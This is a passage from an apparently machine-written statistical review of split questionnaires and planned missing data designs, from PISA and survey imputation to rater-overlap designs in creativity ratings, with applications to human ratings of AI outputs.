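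Statisticians call an imputation model uncongenial when it does not fit the later analysis, for example because it omits a variable which that analysis uses. The omission weakens the relationship between that variable and the imputed answers. Assigning questions at random does not prevent this bias, because it comes from how the analyst fills the gaps. Collecting more data does not remove it, and neither does imputing many times, since every imputed dataset contains the same weakened relationship. This is a problem for an organisation like the OECD, which publishes its data for researchers whose questions it cannot foresee. The usual advice is to include as many variables as possible in the imputation model. The same applies to a developer who publishes rating data. If the developer imputes missing accuracy scores from tone and length but ignores which reply users preferred, later researchers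 will probably underestimate how much users value accuracy.

In PISA, following this advice is circular, because imputing the attitudes requires test scores and drawing the plausible values requires attitudes. A follow-up to Kaplan and Su's work dealt with this in three steps. The researchers first drew provisional plausible values from the test answers alone. They then used these values and the other questionnaire scales to impute the missing attitudes, and drew the final plausible values from the test answers and the completed questionnaire.

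They tried this on 5,611 American pupils from PISA 2006, with 15 scales in the common part and 19 that rotated. They compared the two-form design, the three-form design of 2012 and a design with 19 forms, in which each form had nine or ten of the rotated scales and every pair of scales appeared together on three to five forms. The last two columns of the table describe regressions of test scores on the questionnaire scales, with five imputations of the questionnaire:

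| Design | Missing answers on rotated scales | Pairs of scales never observed together | Coefficients within 0.08 standard deviations of the full-data result | Coefficients whose error variance at least doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two forms | 50% | all pairs from different blocks | 90% | 50% |
| 19 forms | 50% | none | 100% | 47% |
| Three forms | 33% | none | 100% | 10% |

The three-form design did best, but it also asked each pupil more questions, so its better results may not come from the arrangement of the forms. The two-form and 19-form designs can be compared fairly because they leave the same share of answers missing. The 19-form design distorted the relationships less than the two-form design because it gave the imputation model some direct evidence about every pair of scales. It did little to reduce the uncertainty, which depends heavily on how many answers are missing.

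The choice of design did not affect the correlations between attitudes and test scores. This fits Kaplan and Su's explanation, since the imputation model now included the test scores in every case. But the follow-up did not test the explanation directly, because it had no comparison in which the model left the scores out. Both reanalyses also used data from pupils who had received the whole questionnaire, so neither could show whether pupils answer differently when the form is shorter or the surrounding questions change.

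### Some questions from every scale

PISA seems to have gone back to a single questionnaire for all pupils in 2015 and 2018. In 2022 it tried within-construct sampling, in which every pupil answers some of the questions on every scale. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Context Questionnaire Framework* distinguishes this from construct-level sampling, which rotates entire scales, as in 2012.

Some PISA scales have between 6 and 12 questions. According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report*, the computer gave each pupil five randomly chosen questions from each scale that used the method in 2022. It drew a new combination for each screen, so that a pupil would not always see, say, the first, second and fourth questions in a list. The OECD first tried this in a field trial and kept it in the main survey for the scales that still worked well. The four countries that tested on paper could not use the method,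 because a computer has to choose the questions.

A small example shows the difference between the two kinds of split. Suppose a questionnaire has three scales of six questions each, and pupils have time for twelve answers. The table shows which questions three pupils might receive:

| | Enjoyment | Confidence | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Splitting between scales** | | | |
| Pupil 1 | 1–6 | 1–6 | – |
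| Pupil 2 | 1–6 | – | 1–6 |
| Pupil 3 | – | 1–6 | 1–6 |
| **Splitting within scales** | | | |
| Pupil 1 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| Pupil 2 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| Pupil 3 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 4, 6 |

Both designs collect two answers to every question. When the split is between scales, each pupil has no score on one scale, and only a third of pupils have scores for both enjoyment and anxiety. If the questions are split within scales instead, every pupil gets a score on all three scales, but each score is less precise.

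The loss is often small because the questions on a scale overlap. If any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the reliability of a score based on k questions, meaning the share of its variance that reflects the attitude and not noise, is

kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.4, six questions give a reliability of 0.80 and four give 0.73. Suppose 3,000 pupils take part and the true correlation between enjoyment and anxiety is −0.5. After correcting for noise in the scores, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.033 using the 1,000 pupils who answered both full scales, and about 0.022 using all 3,000 pupils with shortened scales. As with Lord's gain in the 1960s, the estimate is more precise because it is usually better to spread a fixed number of answers over more people.

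When the split is within scales, pupils' enjoyment scores are comparable only if the six questions measure the same thing. If some are about lessons and others about homework, a pupil's score depends partly on which four she receives. An item response model can allow for some questions attracting more agreement than others, given enough data to estimate these differences. PISA has plenty of data. With five questions drawn from twelve, about 15% of pupils answer any given pair from the same scale, which is around 950 pupils in a country that tests 6,300.

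The time saved depends heavily on the length of the scale. Drawing five questions from a scale of twelve removes seven, while drawing five from a scale of six removes only one. Pupils also have to read the introduction to every scale, whereas leaving out an entire scale removes its introduction too.

### The 2025 reversal

The OECD tested within-scale sampling again, on selected scales, in the field trial for PISA 2025, but this time it dropped the method for the main study. It made this decision after evaluating the field trial, according to Burg (2024), *Program for International Student Assessment 2025 (PISA 2025) Main Study Update*, a memo from NCES to the US Office of Management and Budget (the memo's date is apparently a slip for January 2025). All pupils in the main study would instead receive one fixed form, which required removing a large number of questions.

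The memo contains no results from that evaluation. The shortened scales may have measured the attitudes poorly, or the OECD may have decided that a simpler questionnaire justified the loss of content. The OECD has since published the *PISA 2025 Assessment and Analytical Framework*, which includes the framework for the questionnaires, but the 2026 *Reader's Guide* still lists the technical report as forthcoming. Until the evaluation is public, the reversal is a reason for caution about splitting within scales, though not evidence of any particular flaw. The reversal also creates a problem like NAEP's in 1986. Pupils in 2025 saw some questions alongside different ones than pupils in 2022 did, so a small difference in a measured attitude between the two rounds could come from the change in the questionnaire.

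### Attributes with one score and attributes with several

A rating project can use the 2022 design if it measures each attribute with several sub-questions. To measure clarity, for example, it might ask whether a reply is easy to follow, uses simple sentences, explains its terms and presents its points in a sensible order. Each rater could answer two of these four questions and do the same for every other attribute. Each rater would then give every reply they read at least a rough score on each attribute.

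Sub-questions about safety are less suitable for splitting. A medical reply might need checks for a wrong dose, a missed emergency and a dangerous drug interaction. These faults are separate, so knowing that the dose is correct barely helps predict whether the reply missed an emergency. A rater who skips a check may miss the only serious error. Sampling the checks can therefore work for estimating how often a system makes such errors, but not for deciding that a particular reply is safe.

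Many rating forms, including those of HelpSteer2 and the Kenyan evaluation, have only one score per attribute, so leaving out a question means leaving out the attribute. Writing three sub-questions for each attribute and asking each rater one of them would not reduce the work, because the rater would still give one answer per attribute. Such projects can split the form only between attributes, as PISA did in 2012. The reanalysis of the 2006 data suggests that they should spread the attributes most closely related to the main outcome, such as users' overall preference, evenly across the blocks.

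## Split questionnaires in surveys: how much precision is kept

PISA's 2012 questionnaire used what psychologists call the three-form design, in which each pupil answers a common part and two of three further blocks. How much precision this design loses depends on what the analyst wants to estimate and on how closely the questions are related.

### One common block and two of three others

Graham, Taylor and colleagues (2006), in *Planned Missing Data Designs in Psychological Research*, describe a design with four blocks of questions. Each person answers block X and two of the blocks A, B and C, so there are three forms (XAB, XAC and XBC), which the researchers assign at random. If the blocks are equally long, the survey can include 33% more questions than any one person answers.

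Rhemtulla and Hancock (2016), in *Planned Missing Data Designs in Educational Psychology Research*, mention a question about suicidal thoughts as one for block X, because a clinician may have to act on the answer.

Suppose 900 people take part, with 300 on each form. The number of people who answer both of two questions then depends on where the questions are:

| Position of the two questions | People who answer both |
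|---|---|
| Both in X | 900 |
| One in X, one in A | 600 |
| Both in A | 600 |
| One in A, one in B | 300 |

In 1995, Raghunathan and Grizzle proposed a more general version, the split questionnaire design. Peytchev and Peytcheva (2017), in *Reduction of Measurement Error due to Survey Length*, describe its main rule, which is that every pair of questions should ideally appear together on at least one form. This is why each person needs at least two blocks besides X. Splitting the questions into more blocks shortens each form, but pair coverage falls quickly. With six blocks besides X and two of them on each form, there are 15 forms and pair coverage is 1/15, so only 60 of the 900 people answer any given pair of questions from two of these blocks.

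### The precision of an average

Take a question in block A, which 600 of the 900 people answered. Their plain average is unbiased, but it ignores what the other 300 people said in answer to related questions. Suppose a question in block X has a correlation of r with the target question. The analyst can fit a line that predicts the target from the X question among the 600 people who answered both, and then use its slope, b, to correct the average:

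adjusted average = ȳ₆₀₀ + b(x̄₉₀₀ − x̄₆₀₀)

If the 600 people happen to score 0.10 lower on the X question than all 900 do, and b is 0.5, the analyst raises the target's average by 0.05. When n people answer the target question and N answer the related one, the variance of the adjusted average is approximately

s² × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/N]

where s² is the variance of the answers to the target question. The related question predicts a share r² of that variance, and for this share the analyst has information from all N people. The rest depends on the n people who answered the target question.

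The effective sample size is the number of complete observations that would give the same precision. Here it is 1 divided by the expression in square brackets. For n = 600 and N = 900, the results are:

| Correlation r | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 0.3 | 619 |
| 0.5 | 655 |
| 0.7 | 717 |
| 0.9 | 822 |

A correlation of 0.5 makes up for only 55 of the 300 missing answers. The ratings discussed earlier include correlations near both extremes. If helpfulness were in block X, HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness would make 600 correctness scores about as precise as 853. At 0.13, the upper limit in the Russian evaluation, 600 scores would be about as precise as 603.

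One way to judge the split is to compare it with a smaller survey in which everyone answers everything. With four equal blocks, 900 people who answer three blocks each give as many answers as 675 people who answer all four. For a question in A, B or C, the split is therefore more precise only if r is above about 0.58. For a question in X, it is always more precise, because it collects 900 answers instead of 675. If there is no common block, as in the earlier example with twelve attributes, the same number of answers amounts to only 600 complete cases, and any correlation makes the split more precise.

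These figures assume that researchers sample people independently and assign forms at random, that the relationship is roughly linear, and that 600 cases are enough to estimate the slope accurately. They also assume that people would give the same answers on any form. Ratings often violate the independence assumption because one rater scores many outputs. The comparison with 675 complete cases assumes that cost is proportional to the number of questions, which is wrong if a rater has to read a long output first. With several related questions, r becomes the correlation between the target and the best prediction from all of them. If some of those questions are in B or C, they have missing answers too, so the formula overstates the gain.

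### Multiple imputation and maximum likelihood

Correcting a single average by hand is easy, but most surveys have many questions with gaps. One general solution is multiple imputation. Axenfeld, Bruch and Wolf (2022), in *General-purpose imputation of planned missing data in social surveys*, explain a common version, in which software handles one question at a time:

1. The software provisionally fills every gap with a random answer from someone who received that question.
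2. It takes one question and fits a model that predicts the answer from the other questions, using only the people who really answered it.
3. For each person with a gap, it replaces the provisional value with a random draw from the range of answers that the model considers plausible. The draw also allows for uncertainty about the model itself.
4. It does the same for the next question, using the newest values for all the others, and goes through the whole list perhaps ten times.
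5. It repeats the process from the beginning to produce several completed datasets, often 20 or more.

The analyst then runs the same analysis on each dataset and combines the results with formulas known as Rubin's rules, after the statistician Donald Rubin. The combined estimate is the average of the separate estimates. Its variance is

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

where m is the number of datasets, W is the average squared standard error within a dataset, and B is the variance of the estimates between datasets. Suppose five datasets give averages of 3.96, 3.98, 4.00, 4.02 and 4.04, each with a standard error of 0.05. Then W is 0.0025 and B is 0.001, so T is 0.0037 and the combined standard error is 0.061. If the software had filled each gap with its single best guess, all five datasets would be identical. B would be zero, and the analyst would report a standard error of 0.05 or less, as if nobody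 had skipped the question.

Full-information maximum likelihood fills no gaps. The software tries out values for the averages, variances and covariances of all the questions, and calculates how probable each person's actual answers would be. For this it uses only the values that concern the questions on that person's form. Kolenikov and Hammer (2017), in *Power analysis for a linear regression model when regressors are matrix sampled*, write the total form by form. In simplified notation, it is

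log L(μ, Σ) = Σ_forms Σ_people log N(answers; μ_form, Σ_form)

where N is the normal distribution, and μ_form and Σ_form are the averages and covariances for the questions on one form. The software adjusts the values until the total is as high as possible. People with form XBC say nothing directly about A. But their answers help to locate the average of X, and people with the other two forms show how A varies with X. In the simple case of one complete question and one with gaps, maximum likelihood gives exactly the adjusted average above.

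Rhemtulla and Hancock consider the two methods about equally accurate. Maximum likelihood is convenient for an analyst with one model in mind. Multiple imputation suits an organisation that publishes data for others, although, as with PISA, the imputation model has to include whatever they will analyse. The usual form of maximum likelihood assumes normally distributed answers, which fits harm scores poorly if nearly every reply gets the safest score. In a simulation with non-normal data, Kolenikov and Hammer found advantages for a form of multiple imputation that relies less on this assumption.

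### Relationships lose more than averages

Only 300 of the 900 people answer questions in both A and B. The standard error of a weak correlation is about 1/√n, which is 0.058 for 300 people and 0.038 for the 675 complete cases that cost the same. Using only people who answer both questions, the split survey would need 2,025 people to match the precision of the complete cases.

Answers to other questions can narrow this gap, but they have to be strongly related. Rhemtulla, Savalei and Little (2016), in *On the Asymptotic Relative Efficiency of Planned Missingness Designs*, calculated how much they help under maximum likelihood. Relative efficiency is the squared standard error with complete data from N people, divided by the squared standard error with the split data. Multiplying it by N gives the effective sample size. Their simplest design has three blocks of two questions and no block X.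 The comparison is again with a smaller complete survey that collects the same number of answers, and whose relative efficiency is 2/3, or 0.67, for everything:

| What the analyst estimates | Relative efficiency of the split |
|---|---|
| Averages, variances, and covariances within a block | Above 0.67, but only slightly when all correlations are 0.2 |
| Covariances between blocks, all correlations 0.2 | About 0.33 |
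| Covariances between blocks, all correlations 0.8 | About 0.8 |
| Regression coefficients between blocks | About 0.35, whatever the correlations |

The split becomes the better design for covariances between blocks once the correlations reach about 0.6, but it never does for regression coefficients. This is probably because a coefficient measures what one question predicts beyond the others, and answers to the others cannot supply that information. Suppose a study would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if everyone answered every question. By Rhemtulla and colleagues' formula, that chance falls to about 63% with the smaller complete survey and about 38% with the split.

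Designers can reduce the loss by having some people answer every question. If 30% do, the relative efficiency of the regression coefficients rises to almost 0.5, after allowing for the extra answers. Putting either the predictors or the outcomes in block X, which everyone answers, raises it to about 0.70, close to the 0.75 of a complete survey of equal size. This suggests that a developer who wants to know which attributes drive users' overall preference should ask every rater for that preference.

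But that calculation covers predictors that share a block. Kolenikov and Hammer studied a design for mental-health research in which each of the ten forms included the outcome and two of five personality traits. They found that spreading the predictors across forms greatly reduced precision, and that the required sample size was unstable, changing with the true strengths of the relationships. A rating project that included overall preference on every form and spread the attributes across blocks would have the same difficulty.

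Precision also depends on which questions share a block. Raghunathan and Grizzle simulated 1,000 people who each answered three of five blocks. According to Rhemtulla and colleagues, the confidence interval for a regression coefficient was only 0.6% wider than with complete data when questions were strongly related across blocks but not within them, and 118% wider when all the questions were weakly related. A complete survey of 600 people, which collects the same number of answers, would widen the interval by 29%. (Rhemtulla and colleagues give 12%, which corresponds to 800 people.) Rhemtulla and Hancock report the simulated losses as 1.2% and 32%, which would make the split questionnaire about as precise as the 600-person survey even in the worse case. Both accounts support putting related questions in different blocks.

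### Tests on real survey answers

Formulas assume well-behaved data, so Axenfeld, Bruch and Wolf tried out split questionnaires on real answers from the German Internet Panel, a survey of the general population. They treated 4,061 people's answers to 61 questions as the truth. In each of 1,007 runs they drew a sample, kept 11 background questions for everybody, and sorted the other 50 at random into five blocks. They then deleted two blocks per person, filled the gaps by multiple imputation and recalculated the correlations. The table shows the errors for the 85 pairs of questions with true correlations stronger than 0.2:

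| How the software filled the gaps | Typical error in the correlation |
|---|---|
| Random answers from other people | About −65% |
| Models for categorical answers, all predictors | −51% to −22% |
| Predictive mean matching, all predictors | −14% to −11% |
| Predictive mean matching, only predictors with correlations above 0.2 | −5% to −2% |
| Linear regression, all predictors | −7% to −3% |
| Linear regression, only predictors with correlations above 0.1 | −4% to +1% |

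The ranges cover the middle half of the pairs. The −65% figure follows from the design. If two questions are in different blocks, 30% of people answer both, and if they are in the same block, 60% do. With random allocation the average is about 36%, and random filling destroys the relationship for the other 64% or so.

Linear regression worked well even though it can produce an answer of 5.4 on a five-point scale. Models for categorical answers avoid this, but they have many more quantities to estimate. A rule of thumb is ten people for each combination of a predictor's categories and the target's categories, or 250 people for a single five-point predictor of a five-point score. The German data had dozens of predictors. A project with twelve attributes has fewer predictors, so the problem should be milder, although rare scores could still cause trouble.

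In a later simulation with the same survey, Axenfeld, Bruch and Wolf (2025) compared ways of forming the blocks (*Composition of core modules and item allocation in split questionnaire designs*). When each block covered a single topic, 32.5% of the estimated percentages were off by more than a quarter of a percentage point on average. Moving one key question from each topic into the common block reduced that share to 24.6%. Mixing the topics at random reduced it to about 14%, with or without the extra common questions. Most of these errors were small, but single-topic blocks also produced more large ones.

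By this standard, the blocks in the earlier twelve-attribute example are poor, because accuracy and completeness are both in block A and would be better separated. A form with mixed blocks can still be coherent, since the software can show the attributes in their usual order and leave some out.

People also skip questions that are on their form. In *The Performance of Multiple Imputation in Social Surveys with Missing Data*, Axenfeld, Bruch and colleagues (2024) added such gaps to the planned ones. Estimates were worst when a lot of data was missing in total, or when many people skipped a question for reasons connected with their answer. If raters often skip the accuracy question because they cannot verify a claim, planned gaps in the accuracy scores will add to the error those skips already cause.

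### Whether shorter forms get better answers

Like the reanalyses of PISA data, these simulations leave out the possible benefit of a shorter questionnaire. According to a review for NCSES, the US statistics agency for science and engineering, the evidence that long surveys reduce participation is mixed, while the evidence that they worsen answers is more limited but clearer.

Peytchev and Peytcheva used an experiment in which a web survey placed six questions about diet and exercise either about 3 minutes or about 10 minutes after the start. They treated the early answers, from 363 people, as the standard. To imitate a split questionnaire, they deleted a random third of those answers and imputed them 25 times. Another 369 people had answered the questions late, as they might in a full questionnaire. Answers were on a seven-point scale:

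| | Early, complete | Late, complete | Early, one third imputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the six means | – | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Average mean square error | – | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Correlation between eating vegetables and eating sweets | −0.29 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Share of variance in body mass index explained | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The comparison is biased towards the split version in two ways. First, the split version's answers come from the same people as the standard, while the late answers come from a different group, and chance alone would create an average gap of about 0.1 between two groups of this size. Second, everyone who gets the diet questions in the split version gets them early, though in a real split questionnaire some blocks still come last. Still, chance cannot explain a gap of 0.39. The late answers also predicted body mass index less well, which suggests that they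 were worse, not just different.

Imputation lost most of that advantage in prediction, since 0.18 is barely above 0.17. Peytchev and Peytcheva got 0.22 by treating the answers as categories, which seems to contradict the German results. But the confidence interval for the correlation between vegetables and sweets then ran from −0.64 to 0.24, so the better figures may be partly due to chance.

Rhemtulla and Hancock summarise two studies that gave some students shorter forms. In one, 21% of those who took a full questionnaire about suicide skipped the follow-up three months later, compared with 7% of those who received only a small part of the questionnaire. In the other, students who took half of a two-hour test scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who took all of it, possibly because they were less tired.

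### Questions that nobody answers together

Suppose a project breaks the rule about pairs. Some raters score accuracy, others score tone, and everybody scores overall quality. Kim, Berg and Park (2018), in *Statistical Matching using Fractional Imputation*, explain that data of this kind usually cannot reveal the correlation between accuracy and tone. The usual way out is to assume conditional independence, meaning that accuracy and tone are unrelated among replies of the same overall quality. For normally distributed scores this gives

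ρ(accuracy, tone) = ρ(accuracy, quality) × ρ(tone, quality)

If both correlations with quality are 0.5, the result is 0.25, but the data are equally compatible with any value from −0.5 to 1. The limits are ρ₁ρ₂ ± √[(1 − ρ₁²)(1 − ρ₂²)], where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two correlations with quality. Even if both were 0.9, the true value could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1. More raters would not narrow the range. In the first example, ordinary imputation software will still complete the dataset and produce a correlation near 0.25, with no sign that it comes from an assumption.

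Regression fails in a similar way. Kolenikov and Hammer describe three forms that all contain the outcome but only one predictor each. If the outcome is overall preference, researchers can learn from these forms that users prefer accurate replies and clear ones, but not whether clarity still matters among equally accurate replies. That depends on how accuracy and clarity are related, and no form measures both. Putting a different pair of predictors on each form solves the problem.

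If the data have already been collected, an instrumental variable may help estimate the relationship between two answers that no rater gave together. An instrumental variable affects one of the answers and is related to the other only through the first. Suppose some raters score accuracy, others score preference, and the developer has inserted factual errors into a random half of the replies. If the errors lower accuracy by 1.5 points and preference by 0.6 points, a one-point increase in accuracy raises preference by an estimated 0.4 points. This works only if the errors affect preference through accuracy alone, so an error that also makes a reply confusing would bias the estimate. Kim and colleagues suggest repeated surveys as a natural case for this method, because last year's answer may be related to next year's only through this year's.

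### Choosing forms by cost

The designs so far give every form to the same number of people. Chipperfield and Steel, in a 2009 paper that Kolenikov and Hammer summarise, instead have the designer choose how many people receive each form, based on the budget and what each question costs. With K questions there are 2^K − 1 possible forms. For two questions, these are the first question alone, the second alone, or both. In that case, they found modest gains over asking everyone both questions.

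A calculation with 1,200 answers shows how the gain arises:

| Plan | People | Effective sample size for each average, r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers both questions | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Everyone answers one question | 1,200 | 600 | 600 |
| 300 answer both, 300 only the first, 300 only the second | 900 | 643 | 804 |

In the mixed plan, the people who answer both questions show how the answers are related, which makes the answers from people who answer only one question more informative. With a correlation of 0.5, this improves precision by only 7%. The plan also needs 900 people instead of 600, so a small fixed cost per person would cancel out the gain.

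### Matrix completion and adaptive questions

Matrix completion, a method used to recommend films, also predicts missing answers. It treats the survey as a table and assumes that a few hidden scales explain most of it. Each person has a position on every scale, u_i, and each question has weights, v_j, for how strongly it reflects each scale. The predicted answer is the product u_i · v_j. The method fits the positions and weights to the known answers, with a penalty for extreme values, then uses them to predict the missing ones. As with the pupils' estimated skills in NAEP, these predictions vary less than real answers, so treating them as data understates the variation.

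Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, used the same model to choose each next question, picking the one that most reduces the remaining uncertainty about a person's positions. Suppose there are two hidden scales, each with a variance of 1, and every question measures one of them with an error variance of 1. After one question about the first scale, the total uncertainty is 1.5. Another question about the same scale would reduce it to 1.33, and a question about the other scale would reduce it to 1.0, so the software asks about the other scale. In simulations and in an experiment on Facebook, asking questions in this order predicted the remaining answers better than asking them in a random order. In the experiment, it also did better than an order designed by experts. The size of the improvement varied between questions. Related work on political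 knowledge shortened a test by 40% without losing accuracy, but that test measured a single scale.

The method depends on a few scales explaining most answers, so it is of little use for the nearly unrelated criteria in the Russian evaluation. It also needs earlier data to estimate the questions' weights. In the simplest version, the uncertainty does not depend on people's answers, so everyone gets the questions in the same order. If everyone stops after five questions, nobody answers the sixth, and its predicted answers rest entirely on the earlier data.

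A more elaborate version by Zhang and colleagues adapts the question order to each person's answers. The missing answers are then missing at random rather than completely at random, so the analysis has to include the earlier answers that determined which questions were asked. Some pairs of questions may rarely or never be asked together, because the software skips questions whose answers it can already predict. A project that adapts its questions can guard against this by giving a random form to a fixed share of people.

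## Creativity ratings: giving each rater only some of the responses

The designs so far leave questions off a form. A project can instead give each rater only some of the outputs, which also saves reading time. This is useful in creativity research, where one study can produce thousands of short responses and several people usually rate each one. Forthmann, Goecke and Beaty (2023), in *Planning Missing Data Designs for Human Ratings in Creativity Research*, worked out how many of these ratings a study can omit before the scores become too imprecise.

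### Raters as test questions

The data came from the Alternate Uses Task, in which people think of creative uses for a common object. The 209 participants had two minutes for a box and two minutes for a rope, and produced 3,236 responses. Three psychology students each rated every response on a five-point scale. They did not agree very well. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the raters always gave identical scores, was 0.42, or 0.56 after adjusting for some raters consistently scoring lower than others.

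Forthmann and colleagues analysed the ratings with judge response theory, which Myszkowski and Storme proposed in 2019. It applies the item response models used in testing, with responses in place of pupils and raters in place of questions. A severe rater is like a hard question because they give few responses a high score. Raters also differ in discrimination, meaning how sharply their scores separate good responses from poor ones.

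The model that fitted best was the generalized partial credit model. If the five scores are numbered from 0 to 4, the probability that a rater gives score k to a response of quality θ is

P(k) = exp(kaθ + d_k) / Σ_h exp(haθ + d_h)

where the sum runs over all five scores. Quality is measured in standard deviations from the average response, a is the rater's discrimination, and d_1 to d_4 describe how readily the rater gives each score above the lowest (d_0 is zero). A severe rater has low values of d. Comparing two neighbouring scores makes the formula easier to read:

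log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = aθ + d_k − d_(k−1)

Each extra unit of quality therefore raises the log odds of the higher score by a.

The three students had discriminations of 0.72, 1.83 and 0.77. Putting their published parameters into the formula gives the average score to expect from each of them, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Quality of the response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
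| One standard deviation above average | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Two standard deviations above average | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

Rater 2 gives an average response the lowest score 82% of the time, but agrees with the other raters about a very good one. Adding a constant to Rater 2's scores would therefore correct the scores for average responses but make those for very good responses too high.

Rater 2's high discrimination means that this rater's scores closely follow whatever the three raters have in common. Forthmann and colleagues describe Rater 2 as much better at distinguishing creative responses, but the model has no outside standard of creativity, so it can't show that Rater 2 is the best judge of the three. If all of them overrate long responses, the estimated quality will include that bias.

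### Planning the gaps by simulation

Forthmann and colleagues recommend choosing a design before the main rating begins:

1. Fit a model to pilot ratings, to find realistic ranges for the raters' severity and discrimination.
2. List every combination of raters and divide the responses equally among them. With four raters and three ratings per response, there are four combinations.
3. Adjust the total by adding or removing one rating for a random share of the responses.
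4. Simulate the study. The software draws true qualities for 1,000 responses and parameters for the raters, generates ratings from the formula and leaves out the planned gaps.
5. Estimate the quality of each response from the remaining ratings, and correlate the estimates with the true values.

They simulated 74 designs, with 500 datasets for each, and aimed for an average correlation of at least 0.80, a common cut-off for research. To calculate costs, they assumed that a rater scores 500 responses an hour and earns $10, or two cents per rating. These are some of the results for four raters:

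| Design | Cost | Average correlation | Standard deviation across simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates everything | $80.00 | 0.832 | 0.116 |
| Four ratings each, minus one for 60% of responses | $68.00 | 0.808 | 0.109 |
| Four ratings each, minus one for 80% of responses | $64.00 | 0.804 | 0.105 |
| Three ratings each, plus a fourth for 20% of responses | $62.12 | 0.801 | 0.105 |

Forthmann and colleagues highlight the last row, which costs 22.5% less than the full design. However, the last two rows describe the same design, and both should have 3,200 ratings and cost $64, a saving of 20%. But $62.12 pays for only 3,106 ratings, so the simulation apparently added about half as many extra ratings as intended.

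That saving comes from collecting fewer ratings, which makes the scores slightly less precise. Precision depended mainly on the number of ratings per response. With three ratings per response, precision fell just short of the target on average, whether the pool had three, four or five raters. Planned gaps let a project collect an average of between three and four ratings per response and share the work among more people without an obvious loss of precision. Collecting a fifth fewer ratings also takes a fifth less time, however long the outputs are.

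The correlations varied a lot between simulations. A real study has only one set of raters, so its correlation could be well below the average, and in the full design one standard deviation below was 0.72. If the correlations were spread symmetrically, about 39% of the full-design simulations and half of the cheapest-design simulations would have missed the 0.80 target. The true shares may be a little lower, because a correlation cannot exceed 1 and the longer tail is probably on the low side. The average itself has a standard error of about 0.005, so the simulations are not precise enough to tell whether the cheapest design reaches 0.80 on average.

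Some of this variation probably comes from how the software generated the simulated raters. It chose severity and discrimination separately, from ranges based on only three people. In the pilot data, the most severe rater was also the most discriminating, but the simulation could combine Rater 2's severity with Rater 1's weak discrimination. Such a rater would give an average response the lowest score about 90% of the time and provide little information. Dropping a fifth of the ratings lowered the correlation by about 0.03, much less than the typical difference between simulated studies. A project may therefore gain more from a larger pilot that identifies uninformative raters than from fine-tuning the pattern of missing ratings.

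A correlation of 0.80 also leaves considerable doubt about any single response. If the responses have a standard deviation of 1, the remaining error has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.80²) = 0.6.

### Why raters have to overlap

Suppose one rater's batch of responses averages 2.5 and another's averages 1.2. The first batch may be better, or the batches may be equally good and the raters may be Raters 1 and 2 from the table.

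The many-facet Rasch model, an older and simpler relative of judge response theory, makes the problem easy to see. Primi, Silvia and colleagues (2019), in *Applying many-facet Rasch modeling in the assessment of creativity*, write it as

log[P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ − β − α − τ_k

where β is the difficulty of the task, α is the rater's severity and τ_k is the general difficulty of reaching score k. In work on AI outputs, β usually stands for an attribute on which high scores are hard to get. Unlike the creativity model above, this one gives all raters the same discrimination. If only one rater scores a batch, an analyst can add 1 to the quality of every output in it and 1 to the rater's severity, and every predicted score stays the same. The data cannot show which version is right. Once a second rater scores some of the same outputs, the difference between their scores reveals the difference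 in severity.

A chain of shared outputs must connect all the raters, but not every pair has to share outputs. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 raters each judged four music samples, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first. A long chain is fragile, though, because each link depends on only two samples and errors accumulate along the chain.

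Real projects can lose their connections without anyone noticing. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* used 142,030 marks from a clinical examination for British doctors, which formed one connected network. When the researchers kept only the marks from the eighth and ninth sittings, the network broke into 19 separate parts, and they could compare examiners' severity only within each part.

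Researchers have also compared ways of arranging the overlap. *A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation* (Hombo, Donoghue and Thayer, 2001) found that nested designs, which keep groups of raters and test-takers separate, biased the scores of people whose raters were unusually harsh or lenient. Spiral designs, which rotate the raters, were surprisingly robust. *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* (DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat, 2023) found that when two raters score each person, it matters little whether each rater shares a few people with many colleagues or many people with two. It also found that when most people receive only one rating, having all raters score one common set works best.

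The Measuring Hate Speech corpus applies a similar idea on a large scale. It contains 50,070 social media comments rated by 11,143 raters, and 70 reference comments received more than 200 ratings each (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026, *Rating the Raters*). Together, the reference comments received more than 14,000 ratings, an average of more than one per rater.

Random assignment can partly replace overlap. If each rater receives 100 outputs at random, the average quality of a batch will typically differ from the overall average by only a tenth of a standard deviation, so a rater's average score is a fair guide to their severity. Estimating discrimination still requires some overlap, because with only one score per output, we can't tell whether a rater's scores vary because the outputs differ or because the rater is inconsistent.

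Group anchoring makes a related assumption after the ratings are collected, by setting the averages of unconnected groups to chosen values, such as the same value for every group. *Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tested it in simulations and on 13 raters' scores for 75 high-school musical performances. It generally worked about as well as a partially connected design for estimating students' scores, especially in larger samples, but the estimates of rater severity were less stable. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, likewise found that shrinking the shared set affected the estimates for raters more than those for test-takers. Identifying harsh raters to retrain or dismiss therefore requires more overlap than scoring outputs alone.

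### Adjusting real ratings

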